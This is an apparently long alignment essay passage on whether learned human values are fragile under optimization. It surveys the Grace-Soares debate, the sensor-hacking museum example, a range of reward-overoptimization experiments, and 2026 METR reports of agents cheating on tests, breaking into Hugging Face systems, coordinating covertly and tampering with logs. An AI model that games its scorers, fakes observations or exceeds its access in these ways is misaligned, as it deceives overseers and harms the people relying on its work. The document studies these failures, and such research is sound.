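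Another of Grace's suggestions is more worrying. An AI might notice how often people leave things as they are, conclude that they want the world to stay roughly the same, and crush every effort to improve it. This AI has misread why people behave as they do, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of observation can rule out such a mistake. Its utility function might fit nearly everything people do on an ordinary day. Whether the result is a disaster depends on the standard. Humanity would not go extinct, but a world like today's that nobody can ever improve may be far worse than what people could otherwise have achieved.

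One commenter answered the challenge with a hypothetical AI trained by negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The AI cures diseases while it is weak, then ends all suffering by killing everyone once it is powerful enough. It has learned its teachers' values correctly, so the example is mainly a warning about whose values an AI learns. But it also illustrates how two very different goals can lead to the same actions until an AI has more options. When that happens, good behavior during training is poor evidence of which goal the AI has.

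### The most face-like image

Nate Soares of MIRI replied to the face comparison on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that he accepted that AI can figure out what a face is, but that if someone asks an AI for the most face-like thing possible, the result doesn't look much like a human face.

The reply is easier to understand with some knowledge of how the portrait website works. The website uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that learn by competing. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator scores how likely an image is to be a real photograph, and the generator learns to make images that get high scores. After training, the website needs only the generator. It feeds in new random numbers and displays whatever comes out, without searching for the image that the discriminator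 would score highest.

Suppose a detector has learned to tell portraits from pictures of cars and landscapes by measuring how much darker the eye sockets are than the cheeks. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the difference is between 20 and 60 in every portrait and below 10 in every other picture, so the detector makes no mistakes on its data. The image with the highest possible score, which such a search might find, has a difference of 255 and consists of two black patches on a white background.

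Real discriminators use much subtler features, but both sides of the discussion that followed expected a similar result. Even a defender of Grace's comparison agreed that optimizing an image only for a discriminator's score works badly. DeepDream, an early image program known for its nightmarish pictures, used roughly this method.

Another participant objected that "the most face-like image" could also mean the generator's most typical image, which one can find by setting all the random inputs to zero, their most probable value. The participant did this with a well-known face generator and posted the result, a normal face. On this view, Soares had asked for something that has little to do with how people use such models.

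A critic of Grace's comparison replied that people don't want a typical result from an AI that is supposed to achieve something. Someone who needs a really good essay wants the best one, not the most probable one. According to a language model, the most probable essay would be a single word, or the same word repeated if one corrects for length. To find the best essay, the person needs a measure of quality that is still accurate for the essays that score highest on it.

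Grace's defender then made the comparison more exact. A face generator is a function that turns random noise into realistic faces, while a learned utility function turns a predicted future into a score close to the one a human would give. Machine learning can learn the first function very well, so the defender argued that it can probably learn the second too.

The critic thought learning to generate faces was very different from learning a utility function. A generator only has to reproduce what faces are usually like. An AI uses a utility function to select the futures with the highest scores, so the function must be right about whatever a hard search turns up. The critic argued that this robustness is much harder to achieve than a good model of typical cases. The theorems support this in principle, because a low average error is compatible with a huge uniform error. The portraits are evidence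 only that the average error can be low.

Another participant thought that Soares and the critic had misunderstood the comparison. Grace claimed that learned models don't leave out anything important, and progress in machine learning has supported that claim. She never claimed that discriminators can withstand a determined search. This participant also doubted that alignment requires a scoring function that can withstand an arbitrarily capable adversary.

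### Sampling and its limits

If the trouble comes from maximizing a score, an AI might avoid it by sampling plans the way image generators sample pictures. Grace's defender pointed out that image generators had not developed the problem Soares described, even as developers gave them far more computing power. Many of them are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. To match a request, a diffusion model can combine a general model of realistic images with a scorer that steers each step toward the request. An AI could perhaps plan the same way, by combining a model of realistic futures with a learned utility function.

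The critic replied that the nudging also puts optimization pressure on the scorer, and that requiring realistic outputs only limits that pressure. The method roughly follows the formula from the railway example, in which an output's probability is proportional to p(x) · exp(k · Û(x)). Here p(x) is how often the unguided model would produce the output, and k is how strongly the scorer nudges it.

Suppose nearly all the model's outputs are ordinary and score 1, but one in a trillion is a monstrosity that scores 2. At k = 20, the monstrosity appears about once in 2,000 attempts, but at k = 30 it appears about 91 percent of the time. As k rises, the requirement to stay realistic protects well at first, then fails over a narrow range.

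Keeping k low can also exclude good outcomes. Suppose one output in a trillion is a marvel that correctly scores 2. Any k low enough to keep the monstrosity rare keeps the marvel just as rare, and a higher k produces both equally often. The critic argued that this hardly matters for faces, because the training images include so many of them. As a better test, the critic proposed a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces. The critic predicted that steering this model toward faces with a scorer would be very difficult or impossible without getting something nightmarish.

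The critic thought most good futures would also look strange to people today, so a planner that stays close to the familiar could not reach them. Grace's defender answered that people can imagine strange futures fairly easily. The defender added that a planning AI could gradually learn to do new things by training on its own plans while its developers kept improving the scorer.

That answer depends on someone being able to score unfamiliar plans correctly. The critic doubted that even a large number of tireless human judges could do it. An AI given a very hard task may find it easier to make the task look finished than to finish it. The judges' scores are useful only if fooling the judges is at least as hard as doing the work.

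Another commenter compared the problem to AI systems in which an actor chooses what to do and a critic scores the choices. The critic can learn from its mistakes as long as people keep supplying correct labels, but when the labels stop, the actor may find behavior that the critic scores too highly. The commenter predicted that a face generator would also start producing weird images if its developers kept training the generator but stopped training the discriminator. A sovereign AI, whose Û nobody can correct, would be in a similar position.

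Sampling is therefore a reasonable answer to Soares for an AI that samples. But Shah's definition of ambitious value learning describes an AI that maximizes, and good typical samples are not enough for that AI. Grace's comparison is a reason to expect Û to include the main things people care about, but it doesn't show that Û would meet the robustness criterion.

### Errors that look good to people

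In their reply to Grace's 2022 essay, alignment researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein agreed that human values are not fragile to errors that are small for every outcome, as the 2ε limit guarantees. But they expected a different kind of error. Û might be almost perfect in simple situations that people easily understand, and completely wrong in some others.

Their main example comes from a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. An AI hacks all the sensors that people use to monitor it, so that everything seems fine when it isn't. For instance, an AI might guard a museum while people watch the camera images and rate its work. During training, the paintings are always safe when the images look good. Later the AI becomes able to feed false images into the cameras. If Û has learned to predict people's ratings, it assigns the highest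 value to an empty museum with perfect images.

This meets Grace's challenge, because the function matches human judgment in ordinary cases and still ranks a disaster at the top. The error is also unlike a difference between two people's values. People may disagree about how to weigh justice against mercy, but Jenner and Treutlein presume that everyone would object to the false pictures if they knew about them.

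More data of the same kind would not remove the error. Grace lists the limited number of examples as one of two main sources of error, but Jenner and Treutlein consider it a lesser problem. They think that even if an AI learned exactly what people would say when comparing any two outcomes, the learned function would be unsafe to optimize, because people can compare only how the outcomes look to them. The function would predict people's answers perfectly but still have an enormous uniform error as an estimate of U.

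In the discussion of their reply, another researcher was more worried that AI would have too few examples of human preferences. One of the two answered that larger models should be better at doing things people approve of, and that people can usually see when a model fails at this. Developers can then improve the model before releasing it. They don't get this warning if the model has learned to look good.

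Faces are a poor guide to this problem because people recognize them so well. If everyone takes a picture for a human face, then for most purposes it is a picture of a human face. People are much worse at recognizing good worlds, or plans that lead to them. A participant in the discussion of Grace's essay argued that an AI trained on human judgments would therefore learn to find whatever people judge to be good, including some things that seem wonderful but are awful.

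Even human face recognition might fail under enough optimization. One participant suspected that an image optimized to excite the face-detecting circuits in a particular person's brain would look very disturbing. Another replied that cartoonists may already do something similar when they exaggerate features, and that cartoon faces don't disturb anyone.

Jenner and Treutlein also noted that a face generator produces faces like those in its training data. An AI can't learn to outperform people this way, because there are no examples of superhuman performance to learn from. The obvious alternative is to optimize against a learned scorer, but the scorers of the time were not robust to such optimization.

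The museum example shows that a disastrous Û could fit everything people have observed, but not how likely an AI is to learn that function. If some of the raters also walk through the rooms, the ratings will depend less on the pictures, and a function that rewards false pictures will fit the data less well. Jenner and Treutlein themselves allowed that things might turn out fine in practice, because an AI trained with a reward signal will not necessarily end up optimizing for it.

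### Fragility as sensitivity

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, reviewed the debate that followed Grace's 2019 argument and concluded that the participants were often discussing different claims. He described the fragility of value as a measure of how much the value of the final outcome changes when something that shapes it changes slightly. That amount is undefined until someone specifies the change and how it affects the outcome, just as whether a glass survives a fall depends on how far it falls and what it lands on.

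Turner called the change a perturbation and the process the dynamics. A perturbation could be an error in the utility function of an AI that maximizes expected utility, or an error in the training of an AI that is still learning about human values. The dynamics include the AI's design and the society around it. A maximizer and a milder optimizer with the same flawed picture of human values may produce very different results. Turner also imagined that social media companies had introduced their recommendation systems to a society that already knew how to manage such technology. People might have given up less of their attention and control, so the same flaws would have done less damage.

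Two people can therefore agree completely about human values and still disagree about whether value is fragile. Someone who expects a utility maximizer to take over the world quickly will probably say that it is, while someone who expects limited AI services to spread gradually, with incentives that prevent the worst results, may say that it isn't. Grace and Soares disagreed about faces for much the same reason. Both were thinking of errors that arise from machine learning, but Grace considered a system that samples and Soares considered one that maximizes.

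Turner also interpreted Yudkowsky's original claim more narrowly than many participants did. In Turner's reading, the claim doesn't imply that people will build a maximizer with a slightly wrong utility function. He pointed out that even if nobody steers the future toward human values, it takes a further argument to conclude that the future will contain almost nothing of worth. The simplest argument he could think of is that a decent world requires resources, and most other goals are easier to achieve by using those resources for something else.

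Part of Grace's 2019 argument concerned how AI's influence and values would change over time. She agreed that imperfect values would be a big problem if an AI took over suddenly, though even then it wasn't obvious to her that all value would be destroyed. If AI gains influence gradually and people can keep modifying it, she argued, the result depends on how quickly they correct its errors compared with how quickly its influence grows. Powerful forces such as corporations and political competition are already not well aligned with broad human values, and laws and social pressure keep them partly in check. Grace found this alarming, but it wasn't obvious to her that imperfect AI would make it worse. By the time people could no longer correct AI, its values might be good enough to produce a utopia, even if not the best one possible.

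When someone later made a similar case for gradual change in the discussion of Jenner and Treutlein's reply, one of the two warned that such change might help people only up to a point. Companies already optimize for imperfect measures such as sales, and people are still much better off than in the Stone Age. But much stronger optimization for the same measures could start making things worse, possibly without society noticing. For example, companies might use AI to write superhumanly persuasive advertisements while their customers use AI to screen them out, and it is unclear which side would win.

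Another difficulty, which John Wentworth had raised in 2019, is that nobody had defined the distance between two sets of values. Descriptions that seem almost identical to people may be far apart in an AI's internal representation of the world. In response to Turner's review, Wentworth suggested asking which measures of distance make value fragile, without bringing in the dynamics. People could then work out which measure applies in each scenario. If a single AI takes over, the relevant measure probably depends on which outcomes it treats as similar. In an economy of AI-run companies, it might depend on which outcomes are equally profitable.

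Wentworth gave a rough mathematical picture of this. Near the best possible world, U may fall steeply in some directions and gently in others. Suppose that

U = 100 − 10a² − 0.1b²,

where a is how far people's freedom departs from the ideal and b is how far the style of their buildings does. If the best world according to Û is off by 2 in the buildings, U is 99.6. If it is off by 2 in people's freedom, U is only 60, even though the error is the same size. If some constraint keeps freedom at its ideal level whatever the AI does, the second error does no harm.

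Wentworth said this picture had a very long list of problems. Turner liked the approach but hadn't decided whether it would lead to good theorems. Uniform error is one suitable measure of distance, because the 2ε limit guarantees that value is not fragile to changes that are small by that measure. Jenner and Treutlein worry that a learned function could seem close to human values by every measure people can check and still be far from them in uniform error.

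### Language models as judges of right and wrong

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies the progress of AI, made an argument about morality similar to Grace's. By then, people could describe a situation to a language model and ask whether it was good. Barnett argued that the answers were sensible enough to show that specifying human values had turned out easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested.

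A reader summarized the argument with a thought experiment, and Barnett confirmed the summary with one caveat. If someone in 2000 had produced a 100-line program that perfectly specified human values, people should have concluded that human values were not very complex after all. They would still have needed to make an AI optimize for the program's results rather than something that happened to match them in training, but they would no longer have needed to work out what the AI should aim for.

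On this view, OpenAI's GPT-4 came close to being such a program. It was much longer than 100 lines, but the part that represents human values must be simpler than the whole model, which also covers chemistry, French and much else. Its moral understanding was far from perfect. According to the summary, it was about as good as a description that a person at the 85th percentile could give. It also held up under almost every variation that arises in practice, unless someone was deliberately trying to break it.

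Nearly everyone agreed that a superintelligent AI would understand human values. But if no weaker AI could, this understanding might come too late to be useful, because the superintelligent AI might already be pursuing other goals. GPT-4 was far from superintelligent, so its developers could use its judgments as a target when training more powerful systems.

Barnett did not claim that this solved alignment. A future AI might ignore the language model's answers, or look for inputs that make the model give wrong ones. He also did not dispute the fragility of value, which he considered a separate and still plausible claim. For example, an AI that shared every human value but thought murder was fine could be catastrophic.

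### Knowing values and pursuing them

Some researchers thought that the main difficulty was getting an AI to care about human values, and that Grace's and Barnett's arguments missed it. A participant in the discussion of Grace's essay said he had spent a decade explaining that an AI would know what people cared about but would not care about it itself. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, had already argued in 2013 that an AI smart enough to be dangerous would probably know how to make itself safe, but that its programmers had to make it care about safety before it became too powerful to control.

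Others replied that Yudkowsky had once emphasized a different problem. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, he called the real problem one of communication, because training data could not fully mark the boundaries of a category like "good". He also used a neural network that learns chess from records of won and lost games as an example of an idea too simple to work. One reader thought AlphaZero, which learned to play chess extremely well from games against itself, had made this passage look bad. The participant who had spent a decade explaining the other problem agreed that the quotation about communication was a good one, and thought the emphasis might have changed between 2008 and 2013. But he noted that a system like AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, also relied heavily on searching through possible moves.

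AlphaZero's search looks for positions that its learned evaluation rates highly, so it tends to steer toward positions the evaluation overrates. It then loses games and learns from the results, because the rules of chess always determine who has won. Nothing comparable determines whether an unprecedented future is good, so errors in learned values can't be corrected in the same way.

Yudkowsky also gave a reason to doubt that knowing what people approve of would tell an AI what is right. In an early discussion with Shane Legg, another AI researcher, he imagined an unfriendly AI that studies people in order to manipulate them. This AI would benefit from knowing what makes people approve of things, but that would include bribes and deception along with honest kindness. It would have no reason to ask what people would think if they knew all the facts and had a thousand years to reflect, because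 they will never have the chance.

This applies less directly to a language model, which can answer questions about what people would think with better information. But the model learns largely from what people have written, so its answers may repeat mistakes that most of them share. The participant who defended MIRI's position thought that Yudkowsky, like most people, had been surprised by how well the AI of 2022 learned vague human concepts while still incompetent at many other tasks. He nevertheless doubted that AI would understand goodness well enough before people lost the ability to change its goals. Human values can change a great deal on reflection, so even a very smart person doesn't fully understand them yet.

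But if developers do manage to make a powerful AI pursue whatever a language model judges to be good, the model's judgments will serve as Û, and the AI will search for the future that the model rates highest. Barnett's evidence covers situations that people normally ask about, with no adversary, but a maximizer behaves much like an adversary because it selects the cases that the model rates too highly.

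The model also rates futures only by their descriptions. The sentence "Everyone reports being deeply satisfied with life" could describe a flourishing society or one where a drug makes everyone say so. A person given only that sentence could also mistake one for the other. A judge at the 85th percentile of human ability may help greatly with everyday decisions and still be easy for a much more capable AI to fool.

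Language models have become much more capable since 2023, which strengthens Barnett's point about ordinary cases. But better answers to ordinary questions would not show that their judgments stay accurate under a powerful search. To test that, researchers would have to optimize hard against a model's ratings and compare the highest-rated results with a more reliable judgment of their quality.

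## Experiments that optimize against learned rewards, 2022 to 2026

Researchers have run small versions of this test since 2022, using answers to ordinary questions instead of possible futures. They train a reward model to score a language model's answers, push the language model toward higher-scoring answers, and check their quality in some other way. Often the answers get better at first, then get worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

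### A large model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that much of the later work copies. Measuring the true quality of the answers would have taken a huge number of human ratings, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The gold model labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score represents U, and the proxy score represents Û.

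Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to give high-scoring answers more often.

One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than "A sponge" and the gold model scored much lower. Results for a single question are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

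To measure how far optimization has gone, Gao and colleagues use the KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the answers the optimized model gives, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0 for a single answer, about 1.4 for the best of 10 and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the average gold score is close to

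d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The gain is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. Roughly, α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β measures how quickly the harm builds up. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its initial value at d = 5.

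| Answers sampled | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed it for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning falls more gently after its peak, returning to the starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also moves the model much further for the same gain, so equal distances don't mean equal optimization pressure under the two methods.

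The fall rules out the simplest kind of error, in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise, as in the hospital example. With that kind of error, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold score on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to give longer answers higher scores, and it still does so when answers are far too long.

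### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and had a smaller β. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

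Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy's errors much sooner. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this evidence comes from only two sizes. It also cites work in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion, and other work in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards.

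The 6.9-billion-parameter result involved direct alignment, which trains a language model directly on people's choices between answers. Overoptimization happens there too, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices between answers as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well. A quadratic curve in d, like the one for best-of-n sampling, fitted about equally well.

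Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the peak gain rises with more data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The peak gain rose in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted almost as well.

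This growth is very slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40 percent, and doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit in a simplified model. If the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, then

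gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. Beyond a K of roughly log M, further optimization can't add much, because the data no longer say which answers are better. A K of 10 calls for about 22,000 comparisons and a K of 25 for about 72 billion.

The robustness criterion allows any amount of optimization, so in this model no finite set of comparisons would keep Û close to the best possible outcome. But the model assumes that comparing some answers reveals nothing about the rest. A value learner that worked out general principles from its data, as de Font-Reaulx proposes, would not face the same limit. The theorem also limits only the gain, so it gives no reason to expect a disaster.

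### When a more accurate judge is a worse target

Some newer reward models are language models that read two answers and write down which is better, sometimes after writing out their reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges with and without this reasoning step to compare short stories. These judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The gold judge had 32 billion and was trained on the votes that stories received on Reddit.

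On stories written by people, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train language models to write stories. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge gave higher ratings to stories from the models trained with judges that answered directly.

They also saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training. An earlier version, which agreed with the gold judge 79.2 percent of the time, trained a better writer than the final version, which agreed 82.3 percent. In another run, the gold rating of a writer trained by a reasoning judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501, on a scale like that of chess ratings. A writer trained by an ordinary model that had not been trained to judge was rated 542 at the same stage.

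The two kinds of judge had learned by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a judge's accuracy on familiar stories was a poor guide to how accurate it would stay once a writer began to optimize against it. The theorems about average error allow for this result, which is a reason not to infer too much from Grace's portraits or from a language model's good answers to everyday moral questions.

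Optimization did not always backfire in these experiments. Among judges that answered directly, the largest produced the best writer, even though that judge was more than three times the writer's size. When Raychev and colleagues loosened the penalty that kept one writer close to its starting point, the writer's gold rating mostly rose and was highest at the loosest setting they tried.

The writer's size seemed to matter more than it had in 2022. With the same reasoning judge, the rating of a writer with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 of training, and that of a writer with 4 billion peaked around step 320. Two smaller writers were still near their best when the record ended at about step 460. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they haven't established that this is the cause.

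All these ratings depend on the gold judge's preferences. In one of the successful runs, 94 percent of the stories at the writer's peak began with the same line, which many readers would consider a serious fault. Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger model compare stories from the two kinds of training. In 42 of 80 cases, it chose the story from training with judges that answered directly, which is close to chance.

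The 2022 gold model also scored some answers oddly. Among 30,000 answers to the question about holes and water, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and the gold model scored it slightly above the sponge. A gold model that shares the proxy's errors will miss some of the damage. Gao and colleagues note that their design also leaves out any gap between what human raters choose and what they really want, the gap that worried Jenner and Treutlein.

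### Checking against correct answers

In arithmetic, the gold standard can be the correct answer instead of another model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on grade-school math problems. A judge received each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and the reward increased with the judge's confidence that the solution was right. Wang then checked the models' answers to 200 new problems.

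The table gives results for the smaller language model, with 0.5 billion parameters, before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge and its size | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
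| Qwen, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

The weakest judge ended up accepting every answer, though nearly all of them were wrong. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge was also far harder to fool than an OLMo judge of the same size.

Most of the accepted mistakes that Wang describes are fluent solutions with an error. In one that a strong judge accepted, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the language model gets everything right until it adds these up to 31 instead of 41.

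Accuracy did not detectably rise before it fell, so these runs don't follow the 2022 curves. To check what the training could have achieved, Wang rewarded correct answers directly. This raised the accuracy of the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter language model by about 5 percentage points. Under the best judge, its accuracy stayed at 61 percent, so that judge's errors prevented an achievable gain. The smaller language model didn't clearly improve even when Wang rewarded correct answers, so its flat result under the best judge is not evidence against that judge.

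By the standards for an acceptable outcome, training with the best judge did the language models no harm but failed to achieve an available improvement, while training with the weak judges made them worse. Wang used the same training method throughout, so the difference came from the quality of Û.

### Ways to reduce overoptimization

Best-of-n sampling with the same proxy can improve answers when n is small and make them worse when n is large. Suppose a proxy ranks the lowest 99 percent of answers correctly, with true quality rising steadily from 0 to 0.99, but every answer in its top 1 percent is worthless. A single random answer has an average quality of 0.49. The best of 10 averages 0.81, because the chosen answer is usually a good one from just below the top 1 percent. The best of 100 averages 0.36, and the best of 500 averages less than 0.01.

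Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe how true quality can change as optimization pressure increases. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They present a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, true quality changes direction at most once if the selection method meets certain conditions, as best-of-n sampling does.

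That is too general. If the top 0.001 percent of answers in the example, as ranked by the proxy, were perfect instead of worthless, quality would rise, fall, and then climb to nearly 1 with a million samples. For best-of-n sampling, the theorem holds when true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

Khalaf and colleagues also provide a method for finding the best amount of optimization. It needs both true scores and proxy scores for some answers. True scores are easy to get for math problems, but they don't exist for a future that nobody has experienced.

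Another approach, pessimism, gives uncertain options lower estimates because their high scores may be mistaken. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to best-of-n sampling on grade-school math. As the number of samples grew, ordinary selection first improved accuracy and then reduced it, while the pessimistic rule kept improving accuracy over the range tested.

Developers can also combine several reward models and trust an answer only if all of them rate it highly. If each of three models overrates one answer in a thousand, and their errors are independent, all three will overrate only one answer in a billion. But models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduced overoptimization, especially when their members had been trained separately from the start. Some exploits still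 worked because every member had the same weakness. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a similar account of the earlier experiments and adds that cautious ways of combining the scores helped most when the training labels contained errors.

A better reward model may be enough to keep the gold score from falling in the tested range. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning against a standard reward model raised the gold score slowly and then lowered it. The gold score rose throughout training when the reward models also learned to score several separate qualities. In a test with unfamiliar data and a stronger language model, even the standard reward model showed no clear overoptimization.

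Developers can also collect new judgments of the optimized answers and retrain the reward model, though they could not do this for a sovereign. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that the benefit would grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each doubling of the rounds would help equally. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained.

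### Agents that work on the scorer

In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that their curves might not hold once models could. In 2026, AI agents made extensive efforts to influence how tests scored them.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated task length is about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of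 these figures a robust measurement.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

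In both cases the agents manipulated the scorer instead of doing the task. This resembles the teacher who changes the grades in the register, an example of causal Goodhart. It also makes the museum example, with its false camera images, less far-fetched. The reachable set was larger than the test designers had assumed, because the agents could do things they hadn't planned for.

These incidents are weaker evidence about learned values. The scorers checked whether an agent had completed a task, which is a much narrower question than whether a future is good for people. The agents were also not built to maximize an explicit utility function, and nobody can tell from their behavior exactly what they were pursuing. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

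### How far the curves can be extended

Most of these experiments optimize far less than the robustness criterion requires. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tests a new kind of reward model by using it to pick the best of at most 405 answers. Even picking the best of 60,000 answers stays close to what the language model would have written anyway, because selection can make an answer at most 60,000 times more likely. An answer that the language model gives once in a trillion attempts would still be picked less than once in 16 million. Reinforcement learning can move further from the original model, but it does so in small steps and may never find the outcome that Û overrates most.

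A proxy could therefore do well in all these tests and still have a very large error that a stronger search would find. The opposite mistake is to assume that a falling curve will keep falling. Two formulas can give similar values over the range of the data but very different values beyond it. For example, one proxy's gold score might fit both d(1 − 0.2d) and d(0.958 − 0.5 log d).

| d | First formula | Second formula |
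|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3.2 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | −10 | −1.9 |

Best-of-n sampling with 60,000 answers reaches a d of about 3.2, where the formulas differ by only 0.05, but at a d of 10 they differ by about 8 standard deviations. Gao and colleagues note that the β term implies an unlimited loss if optimization continues forever. If there is a worst possible answer, though, the true loss has a limit, so the formula must fail at some point. With unlimited samples, the result depends on the quality of the one answer that the proxy scores highest, which can't be determined from a curve fitted to averages over milder selection.

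Most of these experiments also can't test whether a flawed Û leads to catastrophe, because the language models could only write text for a judge to read. The worst outcome in Wang's experiment was a small model that got 98 percent of its math problems wrong. An AI that controlled more than its answers could cause far more harm with an equally flawed Û.

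## Whether an AI must maximize the utility function it learned, 2022 to 2026

The harm a flawed Û can do also depends on how the AI uses it. The experiments always selected answers for high scores, as a maximizer would. People who care about their friends rarely search for whatever would trigger their friendly feelings most strongly. In 2022, Alex Turner argued that an AI could have values in this ordinary sense, and that those values would not have to stay accurate under extreme optimization.

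### Caring about a goal or about its score

Turner imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard. A boy who cares only about her judgment will look for ways to impress her, and as he gets cleverer he will find some that involve no work. To prevent this, her judgment would have to be right about every plan he can think of, because he will pick the one that impresses her most. A boy who cares about the work itself has no reason to look for ways to impress her without working.

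In Turner's account, values are influences on decisions that become active in certain situations. Someone who values candy may reach for it when she sees it, plan to buy some when she is hungry, and salivate when she hears the word. If she stopped salivating, she would still value candy. Turner therefore doubts that it makes sense to maximize a person's values. Nothing in her brain scores plans by how well they serve her love of candy, and the plan that most activated the candy-related parts of her brain might not involve any candy.

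Turner accepts that anyone who chooses between options will sometimes overrate one. A researcher in a bad mood may misjudge one of three projects, but the mistake won't be fatal. The size of the problem depends on how many options she searches. With the bell-curve errors of the hospital example, the highest-scoring of three plans falls about 0.6 units short of its score, compared with 3.75 units for the highest-scoring of 10 million.

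An AI can also avoid overestimates on purpose. Turner's example is an AI that wants to make diamonds. If it examined every conceivable plan, it might find one that involves simulating a hostile superintelligence, and the superintelligence would persuade it that the plan yields a huge number of diamonds. The AI can predict that such a search would end badly, so it works on its manufacturing methods instead.

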